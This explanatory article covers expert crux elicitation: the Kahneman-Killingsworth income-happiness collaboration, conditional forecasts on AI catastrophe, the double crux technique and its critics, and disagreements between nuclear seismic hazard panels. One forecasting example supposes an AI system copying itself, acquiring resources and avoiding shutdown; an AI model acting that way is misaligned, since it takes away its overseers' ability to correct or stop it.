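# Expert crux elicitation: finding the beliefs on which experts' risk estimates differ

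## What a crux is, and why experts' risk estimates diverge

Expert crux elicitation is a set of methods for finding out why experts give different answers to the same question. Researchers have used it mainly on rare or unprecedented catastrophes, such as a severe earthquake at a nuclear plant or human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). On such questions, experts' probabilities can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and there are too few past cases to settle who is right. In a typical session, two people or groups who disagree look for cruxes together, often with a neutral person present. A crux is a belief or question on which a change of mind would change someone's answer to the larger question.

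A dispute about money and happiness illustrates a crux in an area where data are plentiful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on one side. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey that asked Americans whether they had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness during much of the previous day. Respondents could answer only yes or no. Average scores rose with income up to a point, but people earning $90,000 to $120,000 a year scored no lower than people earning more. Kahneman and Deaton placed the end of the rise at about $75,000, the middle of the next bracket down.

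Matthew Killingsworth, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, found instead that happiness kept rising with income. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), he collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them at random moments to rate how they felt right then on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain. The slope was 0.109 below $80,000 and 0.110 above it.

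The two men agreed to work on the conflict together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. According to *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), they began by agreeing that both had tried to measure the same thing, that both results were valid, and that the phone reports were the better instrument. Kahneman's plateau therefore had to be somewhere in Killingsworth's data. They calculated that it should appear just under $100,000, after inflation, and guessed that they would find it only among an unhappy minority.

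They then ranked people within each income bracket from least to most happy, instead of averaging them, and measured how happiness at a given rank changed as income rose, a technique called quantile regression. At the 15th percentile, the slope was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope was nearly the same below and above $100,000 (1.33 and 1.21). At the 85th, it was steeper above $100,000, which neither man had expected.

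Part of the explanation was a ceiling in the Gallup questions. Among people with high incomes, positive feelings already averaged 89% of a perfect score, so the answers could distinguish miserable people from everyone else but not content people from delighted ones. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness, though they called it happiness. Killingsworth had pointed to that ceiling in 2021. Neither side had noticed that the shape of the distribution changes with income. Above $100,000, happiness stops rising among the least happy people and rises faster among the happiest. These changes roughly cancel out in the average, which helps produce Killingsworth's straight line.

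The two sides disagreed only while both assumed that, as income rises, everyone's happiness changes in the same way. If that were true, one curve would describe the whole population and one of the two papers had to be wrong. The assumption was a crux because dropping it let both findings stand and made both researchers revise their positions. Kahneman had to limit his plateau to roughly the least happy fifth of people, and Killingsworth had to accept that there was a plateau.

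In later work on risk, a facilitator is a neutral person who steers the discussion, checks that each side can state the other's view, and records candidate cruxes. Other writers call this person an arbiter or moderator. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from three people who had done this job in scientific disputes. The job included pausing heated meetings, moving the two sides into separate email threads, and chasing busy people for their contributions. One of the three analyzed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favoring anyone.

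Mellers had worked with Kahneman before on an adversarial collaboration, which is joint research by people who disagree and who agree beforehand on what evidence would move each of them. Kahneman coined the name, though he did not know that Latham, Erez and Locke had published a similar exercise in 1988. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he traced his interest to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, some forty years earlier. Each would design an experiment that the other accepted in advance as a fair test. Whenever a result went against one of them, that person found a reason within minutes why it proved nothing. Kahneman joked that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a person's IQ. He wrote a first protocol after a friendlier dispute with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec about regret, and a fuller one after a hard-fought collaboration with Ralph Hertwig,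 published in 2001, for which Mellers was the arbiter. The fuller protocol makes the arbiter responsible for keeping records. It also requires both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and it lets each side propose another once the results are in, so that they can respond to an unwelcome result with a new test instead of an excuse.

The 2023 paper's subtitle, "A conflict resolved", is too strong. Killingsworth and Kahneman resolved their own disagreement, but Deaton took no part, and a note in the paper warns readers not to assume that he agrees. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the same data and let the best statistical fit determine where the line bends, instead of fixing the bend at $100,000. The bend moved to somewhere between $175,000 and $250,000, and beyond it happiness was flat for cheerful and unhappy people alike.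 That flat stretch rests on three income brackets with about 9% of the sample, and Bennedsen asks for more research before anyone draws a firm conclusion. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object to describing an "unhappy group" whose suffering money relieves up to a point, because nobody followed the same people as their incomes changed. The 15th percentile is a position in a ranking, and different people may occupy it at different incomes. Resolving a crux can thus end the argument between the two people who share it without persuading a third person who has a different crux.

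### Probabilities for an event that can happen only once

Kahneman and Killingsworth could go back to 1.7 million reports, but no comparable data exist on human extinction. Experts who disagree about catastrophic risk instead give probabilities for the question they ultimately disagree about, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This is called the ultimate question, written U.

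A 5% probability of U is a degree of belief. The person finds U about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of twenty. An insurer can base a driver's 5% chance of an accident this year on the records of thousands of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of centuries on which to base the probability of U. Neither outcome would prove the person wrong. We can check a forecaster's calibration over many questions by seeing whether about one in twenty of the things they call 5% likely happen. This helps us judge the forecaster, but it is less help in judging a particular forecast. A good record on next year's elections may not carry over to 2100, and distinguishing a forecaster whose 0.1% is right from one who should have said 0.2% would take thousands of resolved questions.

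More can come from asking for the probability in pieces. A conditional forecast is a probability for the ultimate question given that some other event does, or does not, happen. Take as the other event, C, that before 2030 an organization such as METR, which tests AI systems, finds one able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A forecaster's three numbers have to fit together:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

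In an invented example, Ana puts U at 10% and Ben puts it at 1%, and both give C a 25% chance. Ana would raise her estimate of U to 22% if she learned that C had happened, so she must lower it to 6% if she learned that it had not, since 0.25 × 22 + 0.75 × 6 = 10. Ben would move only to 1.3% or 0.9%. C therefore matters much more to Ana's estimate than to Ben's, which we would not learn by asking them only how likely C is. Because the two conditional estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to the current one, it is inconsistent to expect to become more worried whatever happens, though this is a common mistake. A conditional forecast is also not a claim about causes. Ana may think that C would do nothing to bring about a catastrophe and would only be evidence about what sort of world she lives in.

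Ana's and Ben's estimates differ by 9 percentage points, or by a factor of ten. These two measures can rank gaps in opposite orders. For example, the difference between 15% and 18% is 3 percentage points, thirty times the difference between 0.1% and 0.2%. But 18% is only 1.2 times 15%, while 0.2% is double 0.1%.

The right measure depends on the use. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should compare estimates in percentage points, because expected losses grow with them. In a world of eight billion people, a tenth of a point of extinction risk is eight million expected deaths, and three points are 240 million. Ratios are the better measure of how differently two people see the world, because by Bayes' rule evidence multiplies the odds a person gives. Moving from 0.1% to 0.2% takes evidence about twice as likely if U is true as if it is false, while moving from 15% to 18% takes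 evidence only about 1.24 times as likely. Kahneman and Deaton similarly put income on a logarithmic scale, reasoning that a $100 raise means little to a financial executive and much to someone on the minimum wage, while a doubling of pay might affect the two alike.

### Four sources of a gap

Two people can give different probabilities for the same U because they have different facts, make different forecasts, use different definitions, or disagree about what counts as evidence. Most gaps have more than one of these causes, but each cause calls for a different remedy.

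A disagreement caused by missing facts is the easiest to resolve, because a person who has seen an unpublished test result or a new survey of a fault line can show it to the other. Missing facts are probably seldom the main reason that specialists who have argued for years still disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of AI risk, a concerned group and a skeptical group read and argued for many hours, yet the concerned group's final risk estimate was 20% and the skeptical group's was 0.12%. Vox inferred that missing information could not be the cause, because the estimates would then have moved much further. That inference is reasonable, though two people can take different facts from the same page.

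People who share the same facts may still forecast differently. In the summer of 2022, the same institute had run a tournament with both experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, AI experts gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Both groups put the chance of "powerful AI" by then at around 90%, but they disagreed about what would follow. The economist Ezra Karger, who worked on the tournament, suggests that skeptics expect gradual change and a world that is resilient to catastrophe, while those who are concerned expect abrupt shifts. He also suggests that the two sides differ on how well humanity can coordinate and regulate. These are hypotheses, but time can test some of them, provided that the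 events that would test them happen well before any catastrophe.

Experts' risk estimates can differ simply because the experts define terms differently. Isch and colleagues note that some scientific conflicts are illusions, because scholars use one word for different things without checking. "Happiness" in the Gallup data was such a word, and "catastrophe" is another. 80,000 Hours reports that skeptics about AI risk gave a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years. This is compatible with their 0.38% estimate, which was for extinction and had a deadline some nine centuries earlier. An estimate of "risk from AI" needs both a date and an outcome before another person can disagree with it. Experts can avoid this confusion by writing the question down, with a deadline and rules for deciding the answer, before anyone gives a probability.

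The hardest disagreements to resolve are about how to judge evidence. According to Vox, both groups in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. One group thought it was the claim that AI would kill off humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the other thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside machines smarter than themselves. No test result settles which side has the burden of proof. Similar disagreements arise over small scientific questions. Rohrer and Wenz don't dispute the numbers in the happiness paper, only what can be concluded from them. Kahneman admitted that he accepted only experiments "done my way" as challenges to his theories, and he traced this to tastes he had formed before graduate school.

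### What an average conceals

Researchers usually summarize a divided panel by averaging its members' estimates. This is sensible for some purposes, because independent errors partly cancel and the average is often more accurate than the typical member's estimate. But if one expert says 0.1% and another says 20%, the ordinary mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which treats the gap as a ratio, is 1.4%. The choice of formula changes the summary sevenfold, and neither expert believes either figure.

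Neither figure shows why the two experts differ. They could give the same 0.1% and 20% because one has not seen a test result, because they disagree about how governments will react, because only one of them counts a collapse of civilization, or because they hold opposite views of the burden of proof. A reader who has only the average cannot tell which of these explains the gap, and so cannot tell whether to circulate a document, wait five years, rewrite the question or expect the gap to last. The happiness data had the same problem. The average was a straight line, and nobody could have guessed from it that the line went flat for one group.

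For any attempt to explain the disagreement behind an average estimate, it helps to know how people looked for the cruxes, what they found, and whether anyone's estimate changed or improved afterwards. Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and the rest called it complicated. None said that the results favored the opponent. These answers rely on memory, since nobody had recorded the scholars' beliefs beforehand, and nearly all come from projects that reached publication. Even careful records would show only whether beliefs changed, not whether they improved. Moving toward an opponent's view is an improvement if the opponent was nearer the truth, which nobody can yet check for a question about 2100.

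## Double crux: a procedure for two people who disagree

Kahneman and Killingsworth had a huge dataset and an experienced facilitator to help them find their crux. Double crux is a procedure for two people who may have only their own opinions to work with. The term also refers to what they are looking for, a single crux that they share but take opposite sides on. LessWrong's *double crux*, a reference entry on an online forum about reasoning, traces the technique to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs reasoning workshops. *Double crux* (Duncan Sabien, 2017) gave the first formal public account of it. Sabien, who was an instructor at CFAR, called his text a folk recipe because he and his colleagues were still changing the technique.

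Sabien complains that people in ordinary arguments fight over conclusions. Each side guesses at the other's weak points and hides its own, although each knows its own reasons far better than the opponent does. In a double crux conversation, both people say what would change their minds. Sabien thinks this works only if both accept that they might be wrong, assume good faith, believe the question has an answer, and are curious about it or each other.

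### The procedure, with school uniforms as the example

CFAR's published copy of Sabien's account uses the example of two people who disagree about claim A, that middle school students should wear uniforms. They begin by stating their disagreement, which can be a yes against a no or a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.

Next they operationalize it, which means turning a vague claim into a question with a date and rules for deciding its answer. CFAR's version is looser and asks for clear terms, a specific test case and, where possible, a number. For example, it is easier to discuss whether Steve should have said hello when he got off the elevator yesterday than whether he should be more sociable. "Uniforms make students feel better about themselves" is a start, but the pair still has to say what an observer would see in a school where it was true. Some disagreements end at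 this step because the two people discover that they meant different things, which Sabien counts as a success.

Each person then looks for their own cruxes, preferably alone, so that neither starts from the other's ideas. Someone who can't say why they favor uniforms can try describing how they expect uniforms to improve the school. They might say that uniforms would cut bullying in half, notice that they don't believe the figure, and narrow the claim to overt bullying. In Sabien's example, the supporter arrives at claim B, that uniforms soften class distinctions because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes.

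The pair now compares lists. B is a double crux if the opponent disbelieves it, the supporter is willing to give up A if B is false, and the opponent is willing to accept A if B is true. In the example, the opponent calls B "optimistic bullshit". Each person has committed to only one if-then statement, but together the two statements determine what the pair should conclude about uniforms whether B is true or false. They still disagree about both A and B, but Sabien's *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook, defines victory as agreement on the same if-then statements.

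They then check that changing their minds about B would change their minds about uniforms, a step that CFAR calls resonating. The supporter imagines reading a good study in which uniforms made no difference to how rich and poor students treated each other. If the supporter would still want uniforms, perhaps because they make it easier to spot strangers on school grounds, then B is not the crux. The opponent imagines the opposite result and checks whether they would still oppose uniforms.

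B is narrower than A, but nobody can look it up, so the two people start again with B as the disagreement. They go on to C, D and E until they reach something they can research. Sabien's uniforms example stops at B, but a hypothetical C could be that, a year after a school introduces uniforms, its poorer students have more friends among richer classmates than poorer students at similar schools without uniforms do. A survey could test that. If C turned out false, the supporter would drop B and then A. This works only if the pair judged every link correctly. If the links from A to B and from B to C each had an independent 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both were sound would be 64%.

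### What a facilitator adds

Eli Tyre has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, he reduces a session to four steps for the facilitator. The facilitator restates the first person's point until that person agrees with the wording, then asks whether they would change their answer if the point were false. The facilitator then asks the second person whether they believe the point, and whether they would change their answer if it were true.

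In Tyre's deliberately silly example, Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea because it causes cancer, and would have no objection if it didn't. Alex drinks tea all the time and finds the cancer claim crazy, but would be against tea if the claim were true. They have a double crux, so they can move on to discussing whether tea causes cancer. Tyre admits that this depends on four convenient answers (yes, yes, no, yes), and that in a real conversation at least one answer is likely to be different.

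In real sessions each move can take fifteen minutes, and Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours. Most of the time is spent dealing with defensiveness and putting one person's claims into terms that the other can use. People tend to talk around their point for several paragraphs, and the facilitator has to find a sentence or a very short story that the speaker recognizes as their whole point. The facilitator also keeps track of which question is open, which participants do badly because they are busy thinking about the subject.

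Tyre revised the method as he gained experience. In *New post: Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, he says he does not endorse the original steps as a script. He finds that people seldom discover shared cruxes by comparing two private lists. More often, one person makes a point and the other realizes that it would change their mind. His impression, which he bases on no measurements, is that being specific accounts for about 60% of the technique's power and that half of all disagreements disappear once people make them concrete. He advises against three people trying it at once, and suggests that two of them work through their disagreement first and that one of those two then do the same with the third.

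A good facilitator may matter more than the procedure. One researcher took part in a session that Tyre facilitated, and it went so well that the group extended the workshop and canceled plane tickets. He then persuaded the organizers of another workshop to replace several talks with double crux sessions. Tyre was not there, and little came of them. The researcher thought the main reason was Tyre's absence, and the second was that the first session had been unusually lucky.

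### How sessions fail

A pair can follow every step and still find a useless crux. A man who had practiced with Tyre reported that he and his partner disagreed about whether advertising does more harm than good. Their crux was how bad the harms are. It passed the test, since changing his mind about the harms would have changed his mind about advertising, but it only restated the original question. He thought they should have found several cruxes and chosen the most substantial one. Another reader of Tyre's post pointed out that a belief can pass the test because it is a consequence of someone's view instead of a reason for it. A person who learns that such a belief is false ends up confused, because they still have their original reasons for the view.

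Other sessions stall because someone won't consider the hypothetical. A person asked whether they would think differently if vaccines caused autism may just reply that vaccines don't. Tyre finds that this resistance often comes from running two questions together. In a conversation about the Black Lives Matter protests, he kept asking whether it would matter if the leaders were wrong about how to bring about social change, and his partner kept drifting from the question. They eventually worked out that the partner saw the protests both as a strategy and as an expression of pain. If the leaders were wrong, that would count against the strategy, but people could still have good reason to express their pain. Tyre adds that an audience makes such questions harder to answer, because "X would change my mind" can sound to a casual listener like an endorsement of X.

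Anger is another obstacle, especially when only one person knows the technique. CFAR warns that if someone already regards you as an enemy, a proposal to discuss the reasons for their beliefs sounds like a trap. Sabien recommends that you then sincerely ask what the other person sees that you don't.

A failure that matters more for technical subjects is that the pair may rely only on what they already know. A reader of the handbook chapter described people without medical training trying to settle whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They tried to think of testable beliefs when they should have opened a surgery textbook. Experts are less likely to do this within their own field, but a question such as catastrophic risk from AI covers several fields, and nobody is an expert in all of them.

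### Lewis's objection

In *Contra double crux* (2017), Gregory Lewis argues that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ. A double crux requires both people's views to depend on the same consideration, but Lewis's own beliefs on such subjects usually rest on many, some for and some against. For example, if someone convinced him that the argument from evil fails, he would still doubt that God exists, because he has other reasons. A believer who came to accept the argument might also still believe in God.

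A crux can also matter more to one person than to the other. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but thought Shulman might well keep a favorable view if Shulman lost. Lewis adds that "changing one's mind" suggests crossing 50%, which is often unimportant. This is a serious problem for estimates of catastrophic risk. If one expert says 20% and another says 0.1%, both think the catastrophe probably won't happen, so neither would have to cross 50% to agree with the other.

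An invented example shows how a large gap can exist without a double crux. Two experts agree that a catastrophe would require five things to happen in turn. The concerned expert gives each step a probability of 0.8, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and the skeptic gives each step 0.4. Multiplying the five numbers gives their estimates of the catastrophe:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

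0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.01

The experts differ by a factor of two on each step and by a factor of 32 on the result. Suppose they spend a day on the third step and agree on it completely. The probability they settle on appears in both products and cancels out of the ratio, but the other four steps still differ by a factor of two each, which leaves a 16-fold gap. If the skeptic gave in on one step after another, the skeptic's estimate would rise from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and, after the fifth step, 33%.

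How much the gap shrinks in percentage points depends on which expert changes their estimate. If the skeptic adopts 0.8 for one step, the gap shrinks from about 32 points to 31. If the concerned expert adopts 0.4, it shrinks by 16 points. The steps are also lopsided in the way that Lewis describes. If any step turned out to be impossible, the concerned expert would have to drop from 33% to zero, but if a step turned out to be certain, the skeptic would rise only to 2.6%. All five steps are therefore cruxes for the concerned expert but not for the skeptic. In the 2023 study of AI risk, similarly, no single crux explained more than a small share of the gap.

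Lewis prefers the approach he has seen good philosophers use to double crux. Each person offers the considerations that weigh most with them. They rank these by how much their confidence depends on each, discuss them in that order, and move on when the next topic looks more promising. They don't expect to find a consideration that is decisive for both sides, and they stop when reading a book would teach them more than talking. Lewis thinks the good results people attribute to double crux come from the humility and curiosity it requires, and that people with those qualities would do as well or better without it.

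Lewis also proposed a way to check whether people have really found a crux. If I would give up belief B on learning that C is false, then B cannot be true without C, so I should not be more confident in B than in C. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax increase is bad, but only 60% sure of their crux, that it would cause a recession, has made a mistake. He offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes that trained people named would break this rule. The rule is a little too strict, since giving up a belief may only mean falling below 50% confidence, not to zero. On that reading, a 60% crux allows up to 80% confidence in B (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8), so the person who is 90% sure has still made a mistake.

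### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of double crux concede part of this. Instructors usually present a double crux as one proposition, as *A taxonomy of Cruxes* notes, but CFAR's published account already allowed for a person with eight considerations, any five of which are enough. Tyre says that conjunctive cruxes are common. A crux is conjunctive when someone would change their mind if they gave up two beliefs together, but not if they gave up either one alone. In the five-step example, however, the skeptic's conjunctive crux is all five steps. The experts can describe their disagreement this way, but they still have to argue about each step.

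Another reply is that the technique still works when cruxes are matters of degree, because people can look for the consideration that would move them most, even if it wouldn't change their minds completely. Lewis answered that this is sensible but is no longer double crux. He is right about the name, but the graded version is more useful for explaining a gap between two probabilities, because it can also measure a crux that would close only a fifth of the gap.

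Tyre's main reply is that separate considerations rarely line up by chance. If Alice's and Bob's beliefs each depend on fifty factors, it would be strange for most of them to point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob, unless the factors were connected. Whatever connects them is the real crux, which Tyre calls the "generating belief". Another illustration from CFAR is a person who has many reasons, including textbooks and school experiments, to think that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared. If they learned they were standing on the moon, all of those reasons would become irrelevant at once.

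Tyre's reply implies that something must explain why one expert says 0.8 for each of the five steps and the other says 0.4. Perhaps the concerned expert believes institutions notice dangers too late, and the skeptic believes they usually notice in time. If that one belief produces all ten numbers, settling it would close the whole 32-fold gap.

This is a good reply, but it is weaker for five steps than for fifty. If two people's estimates are unrelated, the chance that one is higher on all five steps is 1 in 16. A panel of ten experts contains 45 pairs, so we should expect about three such pairs by luck. Researchers who study disagreement tend to choose people from opposite ends of a panel, where those pairs are most likely to be. So they should test whether a generating belief exists rather than assume it. One test is to ask each expert how all five numbers would change if they changed their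 mind about institutions.

Generating beliefs are also hard to settle. A belief broad enough to affect five steps will probably be something like a general view of how institutions behave or who has the burden of proof. Sabien wanted each round to bring the pair closer to something they could look up, and searching for the generating belief can take them further from that. Tyre thinks facilitators can often make progress even here by trying many specific examples on a person until the pattern in their intuitions becomes clear. This may explain the disagreement very well but leave it unresolved.

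Lewis and the defenders are also thinking of different kinds of disagreement. Dan, a CFAR staff member, expected double crux to be especially useful in cases such as a dispute over whether to revive an old discussion site or build a new one. In Tyre's ideal case, too, two people have to make a practical decision together and have strong intuitions about it. Such a decision has only a few possible outcomes, and one new fact can settle it. Two experts estimating the risk of a catastrophe don't have to agree, and each can adjust their estimate slightly and stop there. Lewis's objection is therefore strongest for the questions on which researchers most want to use crux elicitation.

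### The evidence that it works

In the handbook version, Sabien wrote that the technique "has yet to receive formal study". The evidence he and his colleagues offered for it consists of participants' reports and instructors' impressions.

The most systematic evidence comes from a form that CFAR gave to workshop participants after they had spent about twenty minutes on a disagreement of their own choosing. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux. Sabien had said he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean toward dropping it if they could do so in only 10% to 25%. The result is in the higher range, but nobody checked whether the cruxes were real, and participants were not asked whether they had changed their minds.

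Participants rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10 on average, with an average of 8.1 among those who found a double crux and 7.6 among those who didn't. People may rate a twenty-minute conversation with a thoughtful stranger about a real disagreement at nearly 8 whether or not they find a crux, as Lewis would predict. CFAR had no comparison group, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the technique contributed.

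Tyre thinks that as a facilitator he is moderately helpful in a typical conversation, mostly because a third person frees the other two to concentrate, and that he makes a dramatic difference in perhaps one in ten. He warns that this impression may be biased, and the testimonials he published came mostly from people he expected to be positive.

Lewis gives this kind of evidence almost no weight. The people who judged the technique had invented it, taught it, or in many cases paid to learn it, and he points out that practitioners of alternative medicine can also produce thousands of satisfied customers. The comparison is harsh but fair for the ratings. It is less fair for Tyre's reports of particular disagreements that ended in agreement, since those at least describe the relevant outcome. But agreement is not the same as accuracy, and Lewis suggests that the technique could even make people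 less accurate by encouraging them to give too much weight to the one consideration they happen to share.

CFAR once tried something closer to an experiment. At one workshop, Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the group, while Sabien talked with the other half about how conversations go wrong and what a good one looks like. Sabien reported that the double crux half did noticeably better when participants later tried to resolve real disagreements. But he noted that only that half had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, which could account for the whole difference. A better test would teach this habit to both halves and have someone who did not know which half was which judge the conversations.

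## Earthquake hazard at nuclear plants: tracing a gap between two expert panels

In the late 1980s, American nuclear regulators faced the question of why two large groups of experts disagreed about earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. One group had made its estimates for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research center, and the other for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies. At most plants, the two groups' average estimates were far apart.

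In 1982, the US Geological Survey suggested assessing the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted two studies to compare, so it paid Livermore to study the plants and recommended that the industry do the same independently. A consortium of utilities then funded EPRI's study. Livermore published estimates for 69 sites in 1989, and EPRI covered 56 of them.

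Both studies used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often per year the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. It needs estimates of seismicity (where earthquakes start and how often each size occurs) and of ground motion (how hard an earthquake of a given magnitude shakes the ground at a given distance). As an invented example, suppose a zone near a plant produces a magnitude 6 earthquake once in 1,000 years, and one in fifty of these shakes the plant harder than 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. Those earthquakes add 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 50,000 per year, to the hazard at that level. Analysts add up these contributions for every zone, magnitude and distance.

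Experts have to supply much of this by judgment. At the time, instruments had recorded eastern earthquakes for only 30 to 40 years, and the historical record went back about 300 years. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) points out that in regions where large earthquakes are very rare, scientists do not even understand the causes well.

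### Two ways of asking

Livermore questioned its experts individually. According to Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994), eleven seismicity experts drew maps of earthquake zones and filled in questionnaires about how often earthquakes of each magnitude occur in each zone. Five other experts provided models of ground motion. Livermore combined every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert, making 55 pairs, and ran simulations for each pair to allow for the experts' uncertainty. Its staff kept discussion among the experts to a minimum because they did not want to influence anyone's choice of models.

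EPRI put its earth scientists into six teams and questioned each team as a group. For ground motion, it relied on a few analysts at one consulting company instead of a panel. They held workshops to gather information, then chose three models and decided how much weight to give each. Any one of five people could therefore bring an unusual view about ground motion into Livermore's result, while EPRI's analysts could give such a view little weight or leave it out.

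According to Budnitz and colleagues, the mean estimates of the two studies differed significantly at most eastern sites, but the medians differed much less. The NRC later noted that individual experts within each study had also disagreed. Sobel charts the gap at two plants, Pilgrim in Massachusetts and Shearon Harris in North Carolina, but gives no ratio for either. Livermore's later revision, which brought its results closer to EPRI's, gives a rough idea of the size of the gap, since it cut Livermore's mean hazard at 0.2g by a factor of 5 to 30.

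The difference mattered for policy, and for several years analysts compared the two studies and carried out new ones at particular sites. They found no completely satisfactory explanation, but one clue was that the means were much further apart than the medians.

### How one expert can govern a mean

Suppose four experts put the annual chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is:

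(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ÷ 5 = 0.000208

The mean is about 1 in 4,800, while the median stays at 1 in 100,000. The fifth expert's estimate makes up 96% of the total. Halving the other four estimates would lower the mean by only 2%, while halving the fifth would lower it by almost half. An unusually low estimate has much less effect. If the fifth expert said 1 in 10 million, the mean would be about 1 in 125,000, close to the other four estimates.

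This doesn't mean regulators should always use the median. The median in this example would be the same even if the fifth expert said 1 in 10. If the fifth expert is right, the other four are underestimating the danger by a factor of a hundred, and a regulator would be reckless to ignore that possibility. The regulator needs to know why the fifth expert's number is so different.

Budnitz and colleagues report that in some studies where experts were weighted equally, one outlier's estimate dominated the combined result. Even the outlier did not consider that result representative of the field. In one earlier study, an expert was certain of earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, throughout a region of the country.

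It is harder to say how much of Livermore's high mean came from one of its five ground-motion experts. Each expert was in 11 of the 55 pairs, so an extreme model from any one of them would have affected a fifth of the results, which was enough to produce a high mean in the invented example. But when Livermore questioned its experts again, it found that ground motion was only part of the explanation.

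### What changed when Livermore asked again

In the 1980s, Livermore had asked its seismicity experts for the two numbers in a standard formula:

log N = a − b × m

Here N is the number of earthquakes expected in a year, m is their magnitude, and the logarithm is to base 10. A higher a means more earthquakes of every size, and a higher b means large ones are rarer relative to small ones. The experts also had to say how uncertain they were about each number.

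In an invented zone where a is 3 and b is 1, the formula gives a magnitude 4 earthquake every ten years and a magnitude 7 every 10,000 years. An expert might think that b could be as low as 0.8. If a stays at 3, that value makes magnitude 7 earthquakes 25 times as common. It also makes magnitude 4 earthquakes six times as common, which the records would probably rule out. To keep one magnitude 4 earthquake every ten years, the expert would have to lower a to 2.2, and magnitude 7 earthquakes would then be only four times as common. Analysts who treat a and b as unrelated therefore include combinations that the expert would reject if shown them. These combinations can have a large effect on the mean, for the same reason that the fifth expert does.

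Livermore interviewed its experts in 1992 and 1993 instead of sending them questionnaires. It gave each seismicity expert the earthquake records and the curves that their old answers implied. It then asked how many earthquakes they expected, with upper and lower bounds, at magnitude 3.75 and at a magnitude three quarters of the way from there to the largest they thought the zone could produce. According to Sobel, every expert's uncertainty shrank significantly, but their preferred values hardly changed.

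The ground-motion experts attended a workshop on recent research. They then estimated the shaking in specific cases, such as a magnitude 5 earthquake 10 kilometers from a site, and Livermore combined their answers into a single distribution.

The new seismicity answers reduced the mean hazard at 0.2g by a factor of 5. The new ground-motion answers reduced it by a factor of 1 (no reduction) to 10, depending on the site, so at some plants the ground-motion experts, including any outlier among them, did not contribute to the reduction. Livermore got the same hazard when it used each expert's ground-motion models separately, which suggests that this part of the reduction came from the experts' new answers and not from the new method of combining them.

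Much of the gap closed even though the seismicity experts barely changed their best estimates. The questionnaires had misrepresented how uncertain they were. Some double crux sessions similarly end when two people discover that they meant different things, but here the misunderstanding was between the experts and the people questioning them. One reason for caution is that the experts probably knew which way their interviewers expected the answers to move, since Livermore began each interview by explaining the problem with the first elicitation.

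After the revision, the largest remaining gaps between Livermore and EPRI were at sites with few earthquakes and at sites on soil. Livermore's revised means also remained well above its medians, especially for severe shaking. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the mean estimate of the yearly chance of shaking above about 0.25g was 1 in 14,000, four times the median. For shaking above about 1g, the mean was 1 in 280,000, ten times the median.

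### The committee's procedure

In 1993, the NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some of those involved wanted it to resolve the gap between the two studies, but its seven members chose to write guidance for future studies rather than decide who had been right. In their 1997 report, Budnitz and colleagues concluded that differences between hazard studies come from procedure, not science. This is a strong conclusion for a committee that had decided not to check the two studies for errors, but Livermore's experience with its questionnaires partly supports it.

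The committee thought that much of the trouble came from confusion about what experts were supposed to be doing. It separated four jobs:

- A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis or model.
- An evaluator considers all the hypotheses and judges how credible each one is.
- A resource expert supplies specialized knowledge, such as a map of the faults near a plant.
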